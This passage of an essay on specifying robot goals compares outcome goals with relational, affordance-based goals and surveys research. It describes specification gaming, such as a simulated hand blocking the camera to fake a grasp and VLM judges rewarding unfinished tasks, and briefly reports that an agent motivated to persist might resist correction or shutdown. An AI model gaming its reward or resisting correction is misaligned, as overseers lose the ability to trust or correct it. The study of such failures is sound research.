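A time limit makes holding more attractive because it leaves less time to collect the larger reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 steps left, holding is better if the gap lasts at least 65 steps, or 3.25 seconds.

A skilled arm would probably not need that long to lower a brick. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no time limit and a gap of one second, holding is worth 25 and stacking is worth 82. But these figures assume that stacking always works. If a failed attempt earns nothing, the arm has to succeed at least 31% of the time for stacking to be worth more than holding. An arm that succeeds one time in five averages 16 by trying to stack, compared with 25 by holding. An arm that always holds also never gets better at stacking, so it could get stuck holding even though stacking would earn more in the long run.

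A perfect test of the arm's grip wouldn't have prevented this failure, because the arm really was holding the brick. Popov and colleagues also mention arms that learned to grasp the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. "Hold the brick" was too vague a goal for stacking, much as "point the handle at the person" was too vague for the mug that arrived upside down.

There is a standard way to reward an intermediate step without making it worth repeating or prolonging. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a helper reward doesn't change which policy is best if it has the form

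$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s),$$

where $\phi$ is any number that the designer assigns to each state. Let $\phi$ be 0.25 when the arm is holding the brick and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The arm earns 0.2475 for picking the brick up, then loses 0.0025 for every step that it keeps holding it. If it holds the brick forever, the discounted losses add up to exactly 0.2475, and the total is zero. Holding is then only a hint about how to reach the real goal, which is the stacked bricks.

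Popov and colleagues also found that they could drop the helper rewards if they changed where each attempt began. They started the arm at random points along successful runs by an arm that already knew the task, so it sometimes had very little left to do. Rewarding the arm only when the bricks were stacked was then enough, and all ten arms they trained learned the task within a million steps. This method requires a person or another robot that can already stack bricks, but it leaves no grasping reward for the arm to exploit.

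### Four goals for the same task

Four possible goals show how much each added condition helps:

- *Height.* The brick's underside is at least 3 cm above the table.
- *Contact.* A finger is touching the brick.
- *Firm hold.* Fingers press on opposite sides of the brick, and the brick is off the table.
- *Hold, then release on the target.* The arm has held the brick firmly, and the brick now rests on the other one with no finger touching it.

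Suppose both bricks are 4 cm tall and the arm earns a reward at every step where its goal is satisfied. The table shows when four policies would earn that reward. Under the last policy, the arm lifts the brick and drops it on the tabletop.

| Goal | Stack and let go | Flip | Hold forever | Lift and drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | From lifting onwards | From flipping onwards | From lifting onwards | While the brick is in the air |
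| Contact | Until release | While a finger pushes the brick | From first touch onwards | Until the drop |
| Firm hold | Until release | Never | From lifting onwards | Until the drop |
| Hold, then release on the target | From release onwards | Never | Never | Never |

With the height goal, stacking, flipping and holding earn roughly the same reward, and flipping is probably the easiest to learn. The contact goal gives the arm no reason to leave the brick upside down, but the arm can satisfy it by resting a finger on the brick. The firm-hold goal rules out flipping, but it rewards the arm more for holding the brick forever than for stacking it, because the reward ends when the arm lets go.

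Only the last goal rewards stacking and nothing else, and it does so because it includes an outcome. A goal that the brick should rest on the other one with no finger touching it would give the same results for all four policies, without mentioning the earlier hold. Requiring the hold excludes other methods the designer may accept, such as flicking the brick into place. It also means adding a record of the hold to the state.

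The outcome needs the part about the fingers, though. Popov and colleagues' test for "stacked" checks only the positions of the two bricks, so an arm could pass by holding one brick in place on top of the other and never letting go. If the designer wants the bricks to stay stacked without help, the goal has to include a condition on the robot's body, even if only that it is clear of the bricks.

Engineers who reward contact tend to combine it with outcomes for similar reasons. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025) divides passing an object between two robot hands into four goals: one hand touches the object, the object moves close to the other hand, the other hand touches it, and the object reaches its final position. Omar and Khadiv (2025), in *Learning to Act Through Contact*, give every contact a time limit. A robot hand earns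 a reward for touching the right spot while the command is to hold, and only for touching nothing once the command changes to detach. When the task involves moving a box, the robot also earns a reward for the box's position and angle.

### When a hold only looks like a hold

A robot can't earn a reward for holding something unless a person, sensor or program detects the hold, and the robot can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents without a written reward function. People chose the better of two short video clips, and a program learned a reward function that fitted their choices. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be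 grasping the object.

The trick worked because the people saw a flat picture. A ball 6 cm wide and 1 m from the camera looks as wide as a 4.8 cm gap between two fingers 80 cm from the camera, so the fingers can seem to surround the ball while they are 20 cm in front of it. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines to help people judge depth. They didn't have to change the goal, which was already a relation between a hand and an object.

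A touch sensor would expose this trick, but not every robot has one. *Learning by Playing* used rewards for touch in simulation but had to drop them for its real arm, which couldn't sense touch. To learn to pick up a block, the arm instead earned rewards for closing its fingers, lifting the block and having the centre of its hand within 2 cm of the block's centre. The 2 cm reward is a proxy for touch, just as Popov and colleagues' 3 cm was a proxy for grasping.

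Robots can also exploit force sensors. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) builds such a fault into a simulated robot to study how agents respond. When the robot moves fast enough and its total contact force exceeds 400, it receives a bonus of ten times that force. This rewards the robot for hitting things hard, with a bonus of at least about 4,000 for each step that meets both conditions.

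A more reliable way to detect a hold is to check what happens when the robot lets go. In *QT-Opt* (2018), a robot learned to pick objects out of a bin. After each attempt, it moved its arm out of the camera's view and took a picture, then tried to drop whatever it was holding into the bin and took another. If the pictures were the same, the program counted the attempt as a failure. The researchers checked 28 apparent failures by their best model and found that the test had missed three real grasps. But a hand hovering in front of the camera wouldn't pass the test. The robot's goal was a relation, holding an object, and the program measured it by the outcome of letting go.

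Judging contact from images remains difficult. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes a VLM-guided robot agent that concluded from camera images that its fingers were on both sides of a pudding box. A side view showed that they weren't, and the fingers closed on nothing, which the agent noticed in the next images. In another attempt, it released a bowl near the edge of a plate, described it as centred, and never noticed the mistake. These examples come from three failed attempts, so they can't show which kind of relation VLMs judge better.

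In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a VLM's verdict of success or failure as the only reward. The arm collected more and more reward during training but never completed the task in any of five runs. In tasks like this one, VLMs often reported success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the object. An arm trained on such verdicts has much the same incentive as Popov and colleagues' arm to hold on to the object and not finish the task.

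Their solution, Demo2Reward, uses another VLM to rewrite the judge's instructions before training begins. It looks at the judge's mistakes on a few demonstrations, proposes new wording and keeps it if the score improves. The score is

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}.$$

The weight is small because the judge does much more harm by rewarding failures than by missing successes. In a can-moving task, the original judge accepted every clip that showed the task finished, but also 26.1% of those that didn't. With the new instructions, it accepted 68.8% of the clips that showed the task finished and none of the others, which raised the score from 0.749 to 1.007. A judge that always answered "failure" would score 1, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeated the search several times to avoid ending up with such a judge.

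The new instructions made training more successful on most tasks. When a real arm learned to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original judge, and about the same as with a hand-written success test. Many of the instructions describe spatial relations between objects, such as a mug being fully under a coffee machine. This supports using relations between objects to describe outcomes, but not relations that involve the robot's body. Some of the instructions are strange. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the stick looks red to the VLM when it is next to the gripper. A designer checking the robot's goal would think this instruction was a mistake.

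Robots can satisfy a contact measure in an unexpected way even when the detector is accurate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including one from Batra and colleagues, who were looking for as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to walk. They sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that a value near zero was impossible. Then they removed a rule that ended an attempt when the robot's torso dropped too low. The robot fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly ever touching the ground. The height limit had been preventing this strange solution to a contact measure, just as a contact measure would have prevented the strange solution to a height measure in the Lego case.

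### Why robots that use affordances might game less

No well-known failure like the flipped brick involves robots that work with grasps and keypoints. Relational goals may be harder to game, but the reason could also be that most of these robots imitate demonstrations instead of maximising a reward, and others use a solver that stops when its constraints hold.

Imitation protects a robot from loopholes that its demonstrators didn't use, whatever form its goal takes. If a robot learns from a thousand recordings of people stacking bricks, and nobody in them flips a brick, the robot is unlikely to flip one either, whether its stated goal is a height or a firm hold. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists penalties for straying from a reference policy among the common defences against reward hacking. Imitation offers a similar safeguard by keeping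 the robot close to known behaviour.

The form of a goal can also affect robots that learn by imitation differently from robots that maximise a reward. *RoboArm-NMP* (2024) tested a simulated arm that had to reach a target specified as the pose of its hand, the angles of its joints, or both. The arm that learned by imitation struggled when the goal was a hand pose, probably because several combinations of joint angles put the hand in the same place. Two reinforcement learning algorithms coped with every kind of goal and did best with the hand pose.

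If a constraint in a solver such as ReKep's requires a brick to be 3 cm above the table, lifting it to 30 cm brings no further benefit, whereas a reward that grows with height favors lifting it as high as possible. But a threshold doesn't rule out gaming. Popov and colleagues' grasping reward was also a 3 cm threshold, and the arm still flipped the brick. A solver that minimizes movement might even tip a brick instead of lifting it.

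Thresholds prevent a robot from holding on forever if the program moves to the next stage once the constraints are satisfied, as ReKep does. The robot then has no running total to increase by waiting. A designer could get the same protection with outcome goals by dividing the task into stages that each end with a condition.

### Experiments that come close

A fair test would keep the robot's learning method the same, vary the form of the goal, and count how often the robot games it. No study seems to have done all of this, but several papers have done part of it.

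The closest study is *Contact-conditioned learning of multi-gait locomotion policies* by Ciebielski, Burgio and Khadiv (2024). They trained policies in simulation for a two-legged and a four-legged robot, using the same demonstrations and settings for each policy. Some policies received a desired speed and gait as their goal, and others received the place and time of the next footfalls. The two-legged robot's demonstrations showed only forward and backward walking. When they told it to walk in other directions, the policy with footfall goals followed the command best, while the policy with speed goals could not move sideways as instructed.

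Omar and Khadiv found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. They trained a four-legged robot to trot forwards and backwards, then commanded it to go sideways. The policy trained on contact goals did so, though it had never been rewarded for it, while the policy trained on speed targets hesitated to move. Speed targets worked slightly better when the robot only had to go faster in a direction it had been trained on. In another test, a humanoid turned a box on a table to angles it hadn't been trained on. Its average error was 0.109 radians (about 6 degrees) with contact goals and 0.191 radians (about 11 degrees) with a simple task label.

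These results are good evidence that the form of a goal affects how well a robot copes with new situations. They are weaker evidence about misspecification, because both papers measure how closely the robot follows the goal it is given, not whether that goal was the right one. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because a goal that gives the position of each footfall already includes part of the solution to walking sideways, and someone or something has to plan those footfalls.

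Other comparisons have similar limits. *Physics-informed Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning under Hybrid Contact Dynamics* (2026) ran the same algorithms with the arm's controller receiving either the full state or only the arm's joints and contacts. Leaving out the positions of objects generally led to faster learning and more success, but the paper didn't measure gaming. *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compared goals such as "this block is above that one" with exact target positions, but the training methods also differed. The agents with exact positions needed a more complicated method, which included starting a fifth of their attempts with blocks already stacked.

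### What a fair experiment would need

How often goals are misspecified depends partly on the people who write them, so the experiment should use goals written by many engineers. Each could read a plain-language description of a task and, before seeing any robot attempt it, write either an outcome goal or a relational goal, chosen at random. If a single researcher wrote one goal of each kind, the result would depend too much on that person's skill. If robots gamed 30% of outcome goals and 15% of relational ones, then to have a good chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need to test about 120 independently written goals of each kind, which is feasible in simulation.

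The tasks should include as many in which people mainly care about the result, such as stacking bricks or closing a drawer, as in which they care about a relation, such as offering a mug with its handle free or leaving a doorway passable. Otherwise the choice of tasks could determine which kind of goal appears to be misspecified less often.

The engineers should write their goals for a two-fingered gripper. The researchers could then give the same goals to a wider gripper and a suction cup. They should record separately any goals that make no sense for the new hardware, since a robot that can't pursue its goal isn't gaming it.

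The researchers should vary how much the robots optimize for reward, to separate the effect of the goal from that of imitation. Some robots would only copy demonstrations, others would copy them and then practise with a penalty for straying from them, and others would practise freely for one million, ten million or a hundred million steps. Every robot should receive the same observations, including the state of its own body. The researchers should also test two versions of each kind of goal, one that gives a reward at every step and one that ends a stage when a threshold is reached, to show whether any advantage comes from the relation or from the stopping rule.

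Gaming is easiest to measure when the researchers know the intended goal exactly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) achieves this by building a known gap between the reward and the true goal into a small simulated world. That wouldn't work here, because the point is to find out what gaps engineers leave by accident. Instead, people who don't know which goal a robot had could watch each attempt from several angles, with access to the simulator's exact data, and judge whether it did what the plain description asked. The gaming rate would then be

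$$G = \frac{\text{attempts that satisfy the written goal but not the intended one}}{\text{all attempts that satisfy the written goal}}.$$

Gaming should be measured as a share of the attempts that satisfy the written goal, because one kind of goal may be harder to achieve. Suppose robots attempt each kind of goal 1,000 times. They satisfy the written outcome goal 800 times and game it in 200 of these, and they satisfy the written relational goal 100 times and game it in 25. The raw counts would make the relational goal look eight times safer, but robots game each goal in 25% of the attempts that satisfy it.

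The researchers should first use the simulator's exact data to judge whether a robot has met its written goal, then repeat the experiment with cameras and contact sensors. If relational goals did better only with exact data, the problem would be detecting the relations. If they did better among robots that copy demonstrations but not among those that practise freely for longest, the apparent advantage would come from imitation. The case for relational goals would be strongest if the gap in gaming rates stayed the same or grew as the robots searched harder.

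## Whether affordances can carry what people want

Even if robots never gamed a relational goal, it would be useless if it specified the wrong relation, and a room offers far more affordances than the people in it want used. A breakfast table with ten objects, each usable by a robot in five ways, offers 50 affordances, not counting combinations. The coffee machine in Khetarpal and colleagues' example works as well at midnight as at breakfast, and nothing about the machine or the robot's gripper indicates when coffee is unwelcome. Critics of affordance goals conclude that whatever selects the right affordance can't itself be an affordance.

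Ecological psychologists face the same problem with animals. Segundo-Ortin notes in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* (2020) that perceiving an affordance doesn't make an animal act on it, and that a single object usually offers several, so the animal has to select one. Ecological psychologists have tried to explain this selection without assuming that the animal has a mental picture of its goal, and a robot's designer would need such an explanation too.

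### Affordances that invite

The psychologist Edward Reed modelled the selection of affordances on Darwin's theory. Each affordance has its own cycle of perceiving and acting, the cycles compete, and an intention is the pattern of behaviour that emerges from the competition. Segundo-Ortin objects that Reed doesn't explain what decides the competition. If the winner is whatever helps the animal survive, it is hard to explain why people smoke or bite their nails. Reed also suggested that people learn from others which affordances to use and when, but this doesn't explain how animals without social norms also act on purpose.

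Rob Withagen and colleagues proposed that some affordances are also invitations, which attract or repel an agent. Whether an affordance invites someone can depend on their abilities, their culture, their own history and the evolution of their species. On this account, the coffee machine affords coffee all day but invites its owner only in the morning. The design of an object's shape can also make one of its affordances easier to notice and so more likely to be used.

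Segundo-Ortin finds two gaps in Withagen and colleagues' theory of agency. People can turn down an affordance's invitation to act, and the theory describes agency as the capacity to adjust how strongly each invitation affects behaviour, but it doesn't explain that capacity. Withagen and colleagues also hold that an affordance can invite only someone who is already exploring, so they assume agency instead of explaining it.

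Both objections apply to robots. A designer who wants the coffee machine to invite a robot to use it at eight in the morning but not at midnight has to build in what the owner wants at each hour.

### Affordances within a form of life

Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein replied differently, arguing that affordances exist relative to a form of life. They use this term, from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, for the fairly stable ways of doing things that a group shares. In *Foregrounding Sociomaterial Practice in Our Understanding of Affordances*, van Dijk and Rietveld (2017) give the example of a train passenger whose neighbour has a bottle of water. The bottle affords drinking, but the passenger had better not drink from it. Similarly, a chair would make good firewood, but in human practice it is for sitting on, which the psychologist Alan Costall called its canonical affordance. People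 also climb squeaking stairs differently when they hope not to wake anyone, although the ratio of step height to leg length is the same.

*Cultural Affordances* (Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer, 2016) separates affordances that depend on natural regularities from those that depend on convention. An unpaved road affords walking to anyone with working legs, but a red light affords stopping only to people who share the rule. The paper also distinguishes the *landscape* of affordances, meaning all those available to a population, from the *field*, meaning those that engage one individual at a given moment.

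Forms of life narrow a robot's choice of actions more than invitations do. A robot that had learned human practices wouldn't burn the chairs or give one passenger another's water. Practices also extend the theory to ownership and manners, which the laws of optics can't cover. But they still leave many appropriate actions to choose from. At breakfast, for example, it is equally normal to make coffee, make tea or leave someone in peace.

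The field is supposed to determine the final selection, but Ramstead and colleagues define the field by the individual's "interests, concerns, and states". The concept describes how a person's concerns change what stands out to them but not where those concerns come from, so a designer would still have to supply them.

### Where a robot would get its concerns

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, try to explain where concerns come from. They start from the theory that a brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to reduce its errors. On this view, wanting coffee means predicting that one is drinking coffee, and the error lasts until the coffee is made. The philosopher Colin Klein and others have asked why a hungry creature wouldn't remove the error by no longer predicting food.

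Kiverstein and colleagues answer that some predictions have priority. A human body has to stay at about 36.5 to 37.5°C, so the brain treats any departure from this range as a reliable error, and correcting it comes before other actions. They extend the idea to habits and skills, such as having coffee every morning, which also help make someone who they are. Affordances become inviting when they matter to these bodily needs and habits.

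This explains how living things select among affordances, but it doesn't transfer easily to robots, which have no body temperature to maintain and no morning routine of their own. A designer could make a robot predict a full battery, but that would draw it to the charger rather than the coffee machine. To draw it to the coffee machine, the designer would have to add the prediction that its owner has coffee at eight and prevent the robot from revising it. A fixed prediction about a condition of the world is hard to distinguish from an outcome goal.

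Robots can also pick up something like concerns from their training data. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports how often a vision-language-action model called π0.5 completed the expected task when given an empty instruction. The table shows the results, with 500 attempts in each condition.

| Tasks | Normal instruction | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The scene makes the task fairly clear | 91.0% | 31.6% |
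| The scene leaves the task open | 92.6% | 5.8% |

In almost a third of attempts at the clearer tasks, the robot did what the researchers expected without being asked. The scene prompted an action the robot had learned from demonstrations. That action reflects what people wanted when they recorded the demonstrations, but the person in the room may want something else. The paper concludes that models use the instruction only when they can't determine the goal from the scene. That seems too strong for π0.5, which lost 59 percentage points without an instruction even on the clearer tasks. RT-Affordance's policy also kept the written instruction alongside its gripper poses.

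### Five household instructions

The table divides five ordinary instructions into the kinds of information that a robot would need to follow them.

| Instruction | Relation to the robot's body | Relation to another person's body | Condition of the world | Norm or personal preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand me the knife safely | The gripper leaves the handle free and holds on until the person has it | The handle is within reach and the blade points away from the person | The person has the knife | How careful to be, and who may have a knife |
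| Tidy the table | None | None | Nothing is on the table that belongs elsewhere | What belongs on the table |
| Do not wake the baby | The robot moves quietly | The noise at the cot is too faint to wake this baby | The baby stays asleep | What would justify waking the baby |
| Keep the fridge cold | None | None | The inside stays at about 4°C | Hardly any |
| Put it where she likes it | None | Only if she likes it within reach | The object is in that place | Which place she likes |

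Handing over a knife is the best case for relational goals. A robot could satisfy the final state by throwing the knife or offering it blade first, and the relations in the table rule out both. But if a four-year-old asks for the knife, the robot should refuse, even if it can fit the handover to the child's hand and reach. The handle affords gripping to a child too, so only a norm gives the robot a reason to refuse.

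With the baby, the outcome goal is more dangerous, because a robot rewarded for keeping the baby asleep has a reason to disconnect the smoke alarm. A relational goal that limits the robot's own noise gives it no such reason. The limit can apply to the robot's noise as heard at the cot, so the robot could do noisier jobs further away. In open air, sound falls by about 6 decibels whenever the distance doubles, so a robot that produces 60 decibels at 1 m produces about 48 at 4 m. But the relational goal also gives the robot no reason to close the nursery door when someone else starts drilling. The right goal depends on whether the parents meant that the robot shouldn't wake the baby or that it should make sure the baby sleeps.

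A request to keep a fridge at 4°C supports the case for outcome goals, because the person has asked for a temperature and a robot can check it with a thermometer. An ecological psychologist could reply that cold matters because it keeps food edible, and being edible is an affordance. That is true, and a fridge at 4°C can still contain sour milk. But a robot that tried to preserve edibility would have to judge the food, and it might mistake blue cheese for spoiled food and throw it away.

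Affordances barely help with the other two instructions. The table affords putting the half-finished jigsaw back in its box, and the shelf affords placing a mug anywhere along it. A robot that kept every option open for the woman, by leaving each shelf free and within her reach, would still have to put the mug somewhere. The robot has to know what she likes and, if "it" could refer to two objects, which one the speaker meant.

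### Choosing the affordance a person means

Vision-language models have learned from many descriptions of what people do with things, so they might be able to supply the missing choice. *Can Segmentation Models Understand the World?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this, Intent2Part. Each instruction states a desired outcome in the first person, without naming the object, the part or the action. The model must mark the part of the image that serves the outcome, such as the handle of a suitcase for someone who wants to carry it. Existing methods often marked the whole object or a broad area instead.

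In Intent2Part, the model is given an outcome as the goal and answers with an affordance. A model that did well would show that it can find a way to achieve a stated outcome. That ability would be useful in a robot, but it wouldn't show that the affordance could replace the statement of what the person wants.

*GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) tested which information helps a model choose the right action. The models saw pictures of 19 objects with moving parts, such as doors, drawers and buttons, and had to give the action a chosen part affords. Always giving the most common action would have been right 53% of the time.

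| Information given with the picture | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name | 26% | 26% | 42% |
| The object's name and the part's location | 26% | 26% | 53% |
| The object's name and the part's name | 74% | 68% | 68% |
| All three | 84% | 68% | 89% |

The first row is partly unfair to the models, because the prompt didn't include a purpose. A washing machine has a door to pull and buttons to push, and a model that chose the door was marked wrong if Sattigeri had picked a button. The second row doesn't have this problem, because the prompt gave the part's location, though only approximately for 12 of the 19 objects. The models still did no better than the program that ignored the picture.

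Naming the part helped a great deal, possibly because the models could infer the action from the name alone. The names were labels such as "hinge_door", and in this set of objects each label always went with the same action. When Sattigeri removed the pictures and left only the text, GPT-5's score with the part's name rose from 13 to 17 out of 19. In one condition, though, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 16 to 9 without the pictures.

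In another test, Sattigeri kept the picture the same but asked about a different part of the object, which called for a different action. GPT-5 gave the right action for 86% of 74 such pairs. But it failed all nine pairs in which the action changed from pushing to lifting straight up, and in five of those it gave the action for the original part. It almost never answered "lift" in any test, so it may have been biased against the word.

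The test was small, and all three models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better. None of the prompts mentioned a goal, so the test measures only indirectly how well models choose the affordance a person intends. Still, it shows how easily a test of affordances can turn into a test of vocabulary, which matters because people who ask a robot to start the washing rarely name the button.

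### Judging what a particular robot can do

A model that chooses the intended affordance could still be wrong about whether the robot can use it. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) tested whether GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 could tell what robots with unusual bodies can do. All six robots were cylinders 30 cm wide and 50 cm high, and each had one ability: scooping, pushing, picking, lifting, cutting or collecting. A humanoid with the same capabilities as a person was included for comparison. The models received a short description of the robot and images containing some of 100 everyday objects, and people labelled the correct answers.

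Jones and colleagues scored the answers with

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of affordances the model correctly listed, $FP$ the number it wrongly listed and $FN$ the number it missed. If a robot can push ten objects and the model lists four of them and one that the robot can't push, the score is 8/15, or 0.53. The best average for the six cylinders was 0.50, from Gemini. The best for the humanoid was 0.53, from Claude.

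Most of the errors were omissions, which are safer than false claims but leave a robot idle when it could help. The exceptions were lifting and cutting. The lifting robot could raise only things it could get underneath, but GPT-5 and Claude listed objects lying on the floor as liftable. The cutting robot's description limited it to paper, plastic and wood, but the models listed golf balls, screwdrivers and paint pots as things it could cut. Some of the cutting errors are debatable, since golf balls have plastic covers and many screwdrivers have plastic handles. The lifting errors are clearer, and they concern the fit between body and object, which Gibson's definition requires.

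The problem of selection recurs in the humanoid's results. The researchers were looking for pushing, picking and lifting, but the models often suggested throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a soft toy. A humanoid could do both, so these were real affordances, but not the ones the researchers had in mind. In a preliminary test with the cylinders, adding a very simple description of the task raised the average score by 0.03 to 0.10.

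### Letting the robot have its own standards

Enactivists, whose school of cognitive science is close to ecological psychology, think it is a deeper mistake to give an agent its goals from outside. In their view, a living thing has its own standards, and its surroundings matter to it, because it has to keep itself alive.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, apply this idea to AI. Sutton's criticism of reward functions is unexpected because he co-wrote the textbook that states the reward hypothesis. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a system can judge how well it is doing, and whether the standard comes from the system itself. A program trained on labelled pictures can't judge its own answers, and people supply the standard. A controller that steers towards a target can tell at each moment how far away it is. A reinforcement learning agent can go further and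 judge whether an earlier action turned out well. But in both cases the standard comes from outside. They would like agents to have standards that arise from maintaining themselves, but they leave open whether that means maintaining a battery, hardware or learned skills, and they don't propose a method.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose making artificial agents vulnerable and mortal, so that damage impairs their senses and movements and some of it is permanent. An agent that had to survive for a long time under these conditions would try to keep its own options open. Because other agents can increase or reduce its options, it might learn to protect their options too, and so begin to care for them.

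The evidence for this last step is weak. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite an experiment in which two simulated agents each had to keep its body in balance. The agents did not help just because they could see their partner's condition. They helped only when that condition was part of their own drive, so vulnerability alone did not lead to care. A designer who adds a resident's needs to a robot's drive is again supplying the concern from outside.

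A robot with its own standards would also be harder to control. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being corrected or shut down. They reply, without testing either claim, that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share people's priorities.

Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes removing evaluation by people. Small programs would run in a simulated world and compete for energy. They would gain energy by compressing data efficiently and lose it by computing, and a program that ran out would disappear. Successful programs would reproduce with random changes. The researcher would control the data, the energy rules and the rate of change, but not what the programs become. Zare argues that the programs can't game human intent because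 the energy rule doesn't refer to it, and accepts having only indirect control in return. The experiments are still at the planning stage.

This approach avoids misspecified goals only by not specifying what anyone wants, and the resident still wants her coffee. A designer could make the robot's charger switch on whenever coffee reaches her, which would give the robot its own reason to bring it. But the charger would then act as a reward function, with electricity as the reward. It would need a sensor to detect the coffee, and a robot that needed power could learn to fool that sensor.

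### Asking people what they prefer

Another approach still has people set the standards but gives them a better way to express them. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) build on the method of Christiano and colleagues, in which people choose the better of two clips. They argue that often neither clip is clearly better overall. For example, a robot serving toast might use its gripper fingers in one clip, which is unhygienic, and use a spatula but drop the toast in the other.

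Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) works as follows:

1. People watch two complete attempts and compare them on aspects that they name in their own words, such as speed, safety or carefulness.
2. A network learns to score any attempt on any named aspect, so that the scores fit the choices.
3. A robot policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions, given the scores that each attempt received on a chosen set of aspects. It learns from bad attempts as well as good ones.
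4. When the robot is in use, someone asks for high scores on the aspects that matter. The researchers can also collect new attempts and repeat the process.

The network assumes that the probability of someone preferring attempt $\tau_1$ to attempt $\tau_2$ on aspect $l$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau_1, l) - r(\tau_2, l))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Suppose the attempt with the fingers scores 2 for speed and 0 for hygiene, and the attempt with the spatula scores 0 and 3. People should then call the first attempt faster 88% of the time and more hygienic only 5% of the time. Someone who had to make one overall choice would have to decide how much hygiene is worth in seconds.

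Torne and colleagues tested FPL on four real-world tasks: putting a cube in a chosen bowl, folding shorts, serving toast and setting a table. With 20 trials per method, FPL beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points. In a simulated task of putting objects in containers, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a method based on single overall preferences, a difference well within the margin of error.

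In the table-setting task, robots trained on outcomes alone, meaning whether an attempt had succeeded, learned to put things in the right places but often dropped the plates instead of setting them down. People who could name "carefulness" as a separate aspect corrected this without defining carefulness as a force or a height.

Keeping the aspects separate also let the robot combine them in new ways. In another simulation, the recordings showed a robot fitting a nut quickly onto the left peg and slowly onto the right one. The FPL policy learned to fit the nut quickly onto the right peg, a combination it had never seen. The same policy switched to the left peg when the researchers asked for different scores. A household robot should similarly put a mug on a different shelf for a different person.

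For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and used 41 different labels. Preferences like these can concern results, such as whether the toast reached the plate, or relations to the robot's body, such as whether its fingers touched the toast. Designers therefore don't have to choose between outcome goals and relational goals before they know what people care about. FPL still produces scores. Because these depend on the whole history of an attempt, they are rewards in the broad sense covered by Bowling and colleagues' theorem, but not Markov rewards over a single camera image.

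The preferences belong to whoever makes the comparisons, and these people may not share the taste of the woman who wants her mug in a particular place. She could compare a few attempts herself, and FPL makes this less tedious, because each judgement takes less time when people make several about the same pair of videos. But the current policy works only with the aspects chosen during training. If a baby arrives and she starts to care about noise, someone will have to collect new comparisons and retrain the robot.
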